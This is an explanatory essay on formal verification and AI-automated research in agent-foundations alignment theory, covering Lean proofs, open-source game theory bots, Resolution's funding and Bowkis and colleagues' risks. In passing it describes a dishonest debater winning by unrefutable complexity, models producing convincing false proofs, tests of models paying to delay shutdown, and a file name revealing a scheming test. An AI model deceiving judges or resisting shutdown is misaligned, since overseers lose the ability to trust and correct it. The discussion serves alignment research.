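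Lean guarantees that the conclusion follows from those definitions and axioms. It does not guarantee that the definitions mean what their names suggest. Suppose a theorist gives each agent a a list D of dangerous situations and defines safety as follows:

$$\text{Safe}(a) \iff a \text{ stops in every situation on } D$$

If a definition calls an agent safe when it stops in every situation on its list, then an agent with an empty list counts as safe whatever it does. Lean will accept a proof that such an agent is safe, because the proof is correct. A reader would notice the flaw in a one-line definition but could easily miss it in one that runs to several pages.

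Mathematicians had agreed on what a sofic group is long before anyone knew whether every group was sofic, so a correct proof settled the question. Theorists of agency have no comparable agreement on their definitions. As Altair noted on LessWrong, mathematics does not require axioms to reflect anything real, and neither does Lean. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in Lean and defines several ideas from AI alignment, including a safety constraint that puts an upper limit on catastrophic outcomes. Lean can confirm what follows for an agent that meets the constraint, but the claim that any trained system meets it is a bridging assumption.

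A paper may have a computer check only some of its claims. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) comes with a Lean project that covers many of its results, but the paper lists several standard facts that the project has not yet formalised.

### Two open questions about idealised agents

Researchers have already used Lean on problems from this field. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code, the setting in which Critch had proved that cooperation is possible. Two of these programs search for proofs up to a length limit. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and CupodBot defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues had left open what happens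 when the two play each other.

Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other. It also turns any proof that CupodBot will cooperate into an equally long proof that DupocBot will defect, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have a proof that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would defect because it had found a proof that DupocBot defects. That is impossible in a system that proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

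The argument requires the swapped proof to have exactly the same length. A logic that represented cooperation as 0 and defection as 1 would not treat them alike, so Duclaux and colleagues designed a proof system whose axioms do not specify which action is 0 and which is 1. Critch and colleagues had not specified their system in detail, so the new theorem settles the question for one reasonable version of it. Lean checked the reasoning about that version, but people had to judge that the version was reasonable.

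Duclaux and colleagues also had to decide how much each program can see, since real AI systems rarely get to read each other's code. They proved that if each player can change its action without changing what the other observes, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so both defect. In their simulations, programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other. Unlike the original theorem, these results show when cooperation by proof could matter.

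In the other case, AI systems found the proofs themselves. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims partly to find fast methods of predicting sequences with a guaranteed limit on mistakes. One way to measure a sequence's complexity is to count the steps needed to build it by interleaving shorter sequences, as a1b2c3 interleaves abc and 123. Another is to count the instructions needed to produce it when each instruction copies evenly spaced symbols from earlier positions. Kosoy had a fast predictor with a guarantee based on the copying measure and wanted one based on the interleaving measure. Kosoy proved that, for a sequence of n symbols, the copying measure is at most about n^(1/3) times the interleaving measure, and asked whether this limit could be lowered.

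*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) shows that the right exponent is 1/4. Leaving constants aside, this lowers the largest possible factor for a trillion symbols from 10,000 to about 1,000. The guarantee Kosoy wanted would need a factor that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of n, and the logarithm is about 40 here. The theorem rules that out, so theorists now know that this approach cannot provide the guarantee.

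AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. OpenAI's system audited the whole paper four times, and three of the audits found errors, which later rounds corrected. Mayer chose the research directions and asked for simpler proofs. Mayer also compared the main Lean definitions and theorem statements with the text, a check that Lean cannot perform.

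### Which steps a computer can check

In both cases, people had already stated the problem. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith calls research "conceptual" if people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, rather than by experiments or formal methods such as proof. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it is not conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions.

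Carlsmith puts theories of agency and attempts to formalise concepts in the conceptual class, and considers people's record of evaluating such work weak. But one project can contain steps of every kind. Thornley's work on shutdown is an example:

| Step | Example | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem | Ask what would make an agent neutral about when it shuts down | Judgement |
| Define the terms | Say that an agent lacks a preference if it chooses at random | Judgement, with some help from proof |
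| Prove a theorem | Show that certain conditions imply neutrality | Formal methods |
| Compare a trained system with the theorem | See whether a language model pays to delay its shutdown | Experiment |
| Extend the result to far more capable systems | Predict that they will stay neutral | Judgement, until such systems exist |
| Decide what the result is worth | Judge whether it would make AI safer | Judgement |

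A proof can expose a bad definition, as it did with Soares and colleagues' formula for the shutdown button, but it cannot show that a definition with no known fault is the right one. AI systems that prove theorems therefore speed up the work in one row of the table and part of another. AI systems that write code speed up the experiments, but the other steps still depend on judgement.

### The case for automating theory

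In June 2026 researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of neural networks, announced a nonprofit called Sequent, soon renamed Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, listed agent foundations among Resolution's first areas of research in an interview with 80,000 Hours, and said that theory may be easier to automate than experiment. AI systems are best at tasks where a computer can check whether they have succeeded, and a computer can check a proof.

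Sequent argued in its announcement that automated research needs a way to tell real progress from apparent progress, and that theory and experiment are different filters for this. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good. An experiment that passes every good idea and a tenth of the bad ones leaves 10 good ideas and 99 bad ones, so about 9 per cent of the remaining ideas are good. If requiring proof then removes nine-tenths of the remaining bad ideas and none of the good ones, about half of what is left is good.

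Irving gave an example from debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue and a judge rewards the winner. The method relies on the honest side being able to expose the other's mistakes. When Beth Barnes tested it at OpenAI with people arguing about physics problems, a dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. Researchers first found this problem in experiments, though theorists can easily describe it in a mathematical model.

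Sequent's founders hope to prove that, under certain assumptions about training, a training method becomes safe given enough time and data. They then hope to bring real training as close as possible to those assumptions. They do not expect to prove that neural networks are safe. They concede that their theories and proofs will be "toy", so an experiment could always add to the confidence a proof gives. They also admit that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their largest models, and that automation may not work in time.

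Resolution will have far more money than MIRI had. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is certain and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave MIRI much less. The new grant shows that the funder now sees more promise in alignment theory when AI systems do much of the work, but it covers several fields and many experiments, so it is not a judgment on agent foundations in particular.

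### Errors that no checker catches

Irving also co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how this plan could go wrong. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can agree whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Proving a theorem is crisp, and deciding what a paper implies is fuzzy. The main concern is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because AI agents trained on human approval will then make the mistakes that people fail to notice.

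Proof checkers catch one of the problems Bowkis and colleagues describe, the convincing but false proofs that language models have produced. But if reviewers become less careful because Lean has accepted a proof, they will more easily miss mistakes in the definitions. Some of those mistakes may be ones no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI doing research that names a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model being tested that it is in a test.

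They also warn against treating related results as separate evidence. Suppose ten papers each give a reason to think a system is safe. Each reason has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and one sound reason would be enough. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if the only possible error is a definition of agency that all ten papers share, the chance is 10 per cent, even if Lean has verified every proof.

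In most sciences, later experiments correct errors of judgement. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot rely on this, because a company could release a dangerous system on the basis of a mistaken assessment before anyone finds the mistake. Results from automated researchers so far do not answer this concern. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports success on ten known faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and warns that this success may not carry over to open-ended work that is hard to supervise.

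Researchers can test judgement to some extent. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing whether AI assistance helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends. In agent foundations, an experimenter could train a model only on text from before 2016 and see whether it proposes anything like the definition of a logical inductor.

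### What theorists have found in practice

Two theorists who work together reported in 2026 that they tried to hand work to language models about once a day. The models were most useful for finding known facts. They could sometimes finish a dense but conceptually simple proof by combining a few such facts, and they wrote code for simple experiments quickly and well. The models were almost always useless for anything new, because they joined relevant-sounding words into sentences that made no sense. When asked later about two newer models, Fable and Sol, the theorists said they were still testing them and had seen clear improvement only on tasks that earlier models already did fairly well.

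This is one team's experience, and it seems to conflict with Mayer's. The tasks may explain the difference, since Kosoy had already supplied exact definitions and a precise question, while the two theorists wanted new concepts. According to Anthropic (2026), the mathematicians who created First Proof, a test of AI on research problems, similarly observe that most research consists of working out what the question is. But Mayer also used later models, so comparing the two cases cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the model.

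Open Philanthropy's reviewers judged MIRI's papers partly by how hard the results were to obtain. Now that a model can settle a decade-old problem for less than $2,000, a difficult proof is much weaker evidence of a productive research programme. But theorists could also use these models to work out the consequences of each proposed definition of agency and find out which definitions imply which others. If one definition turned out to have many properties that people had wanted for separate reasons, as the definition of a logical inductor did, theorists would have better grounds for building on it.
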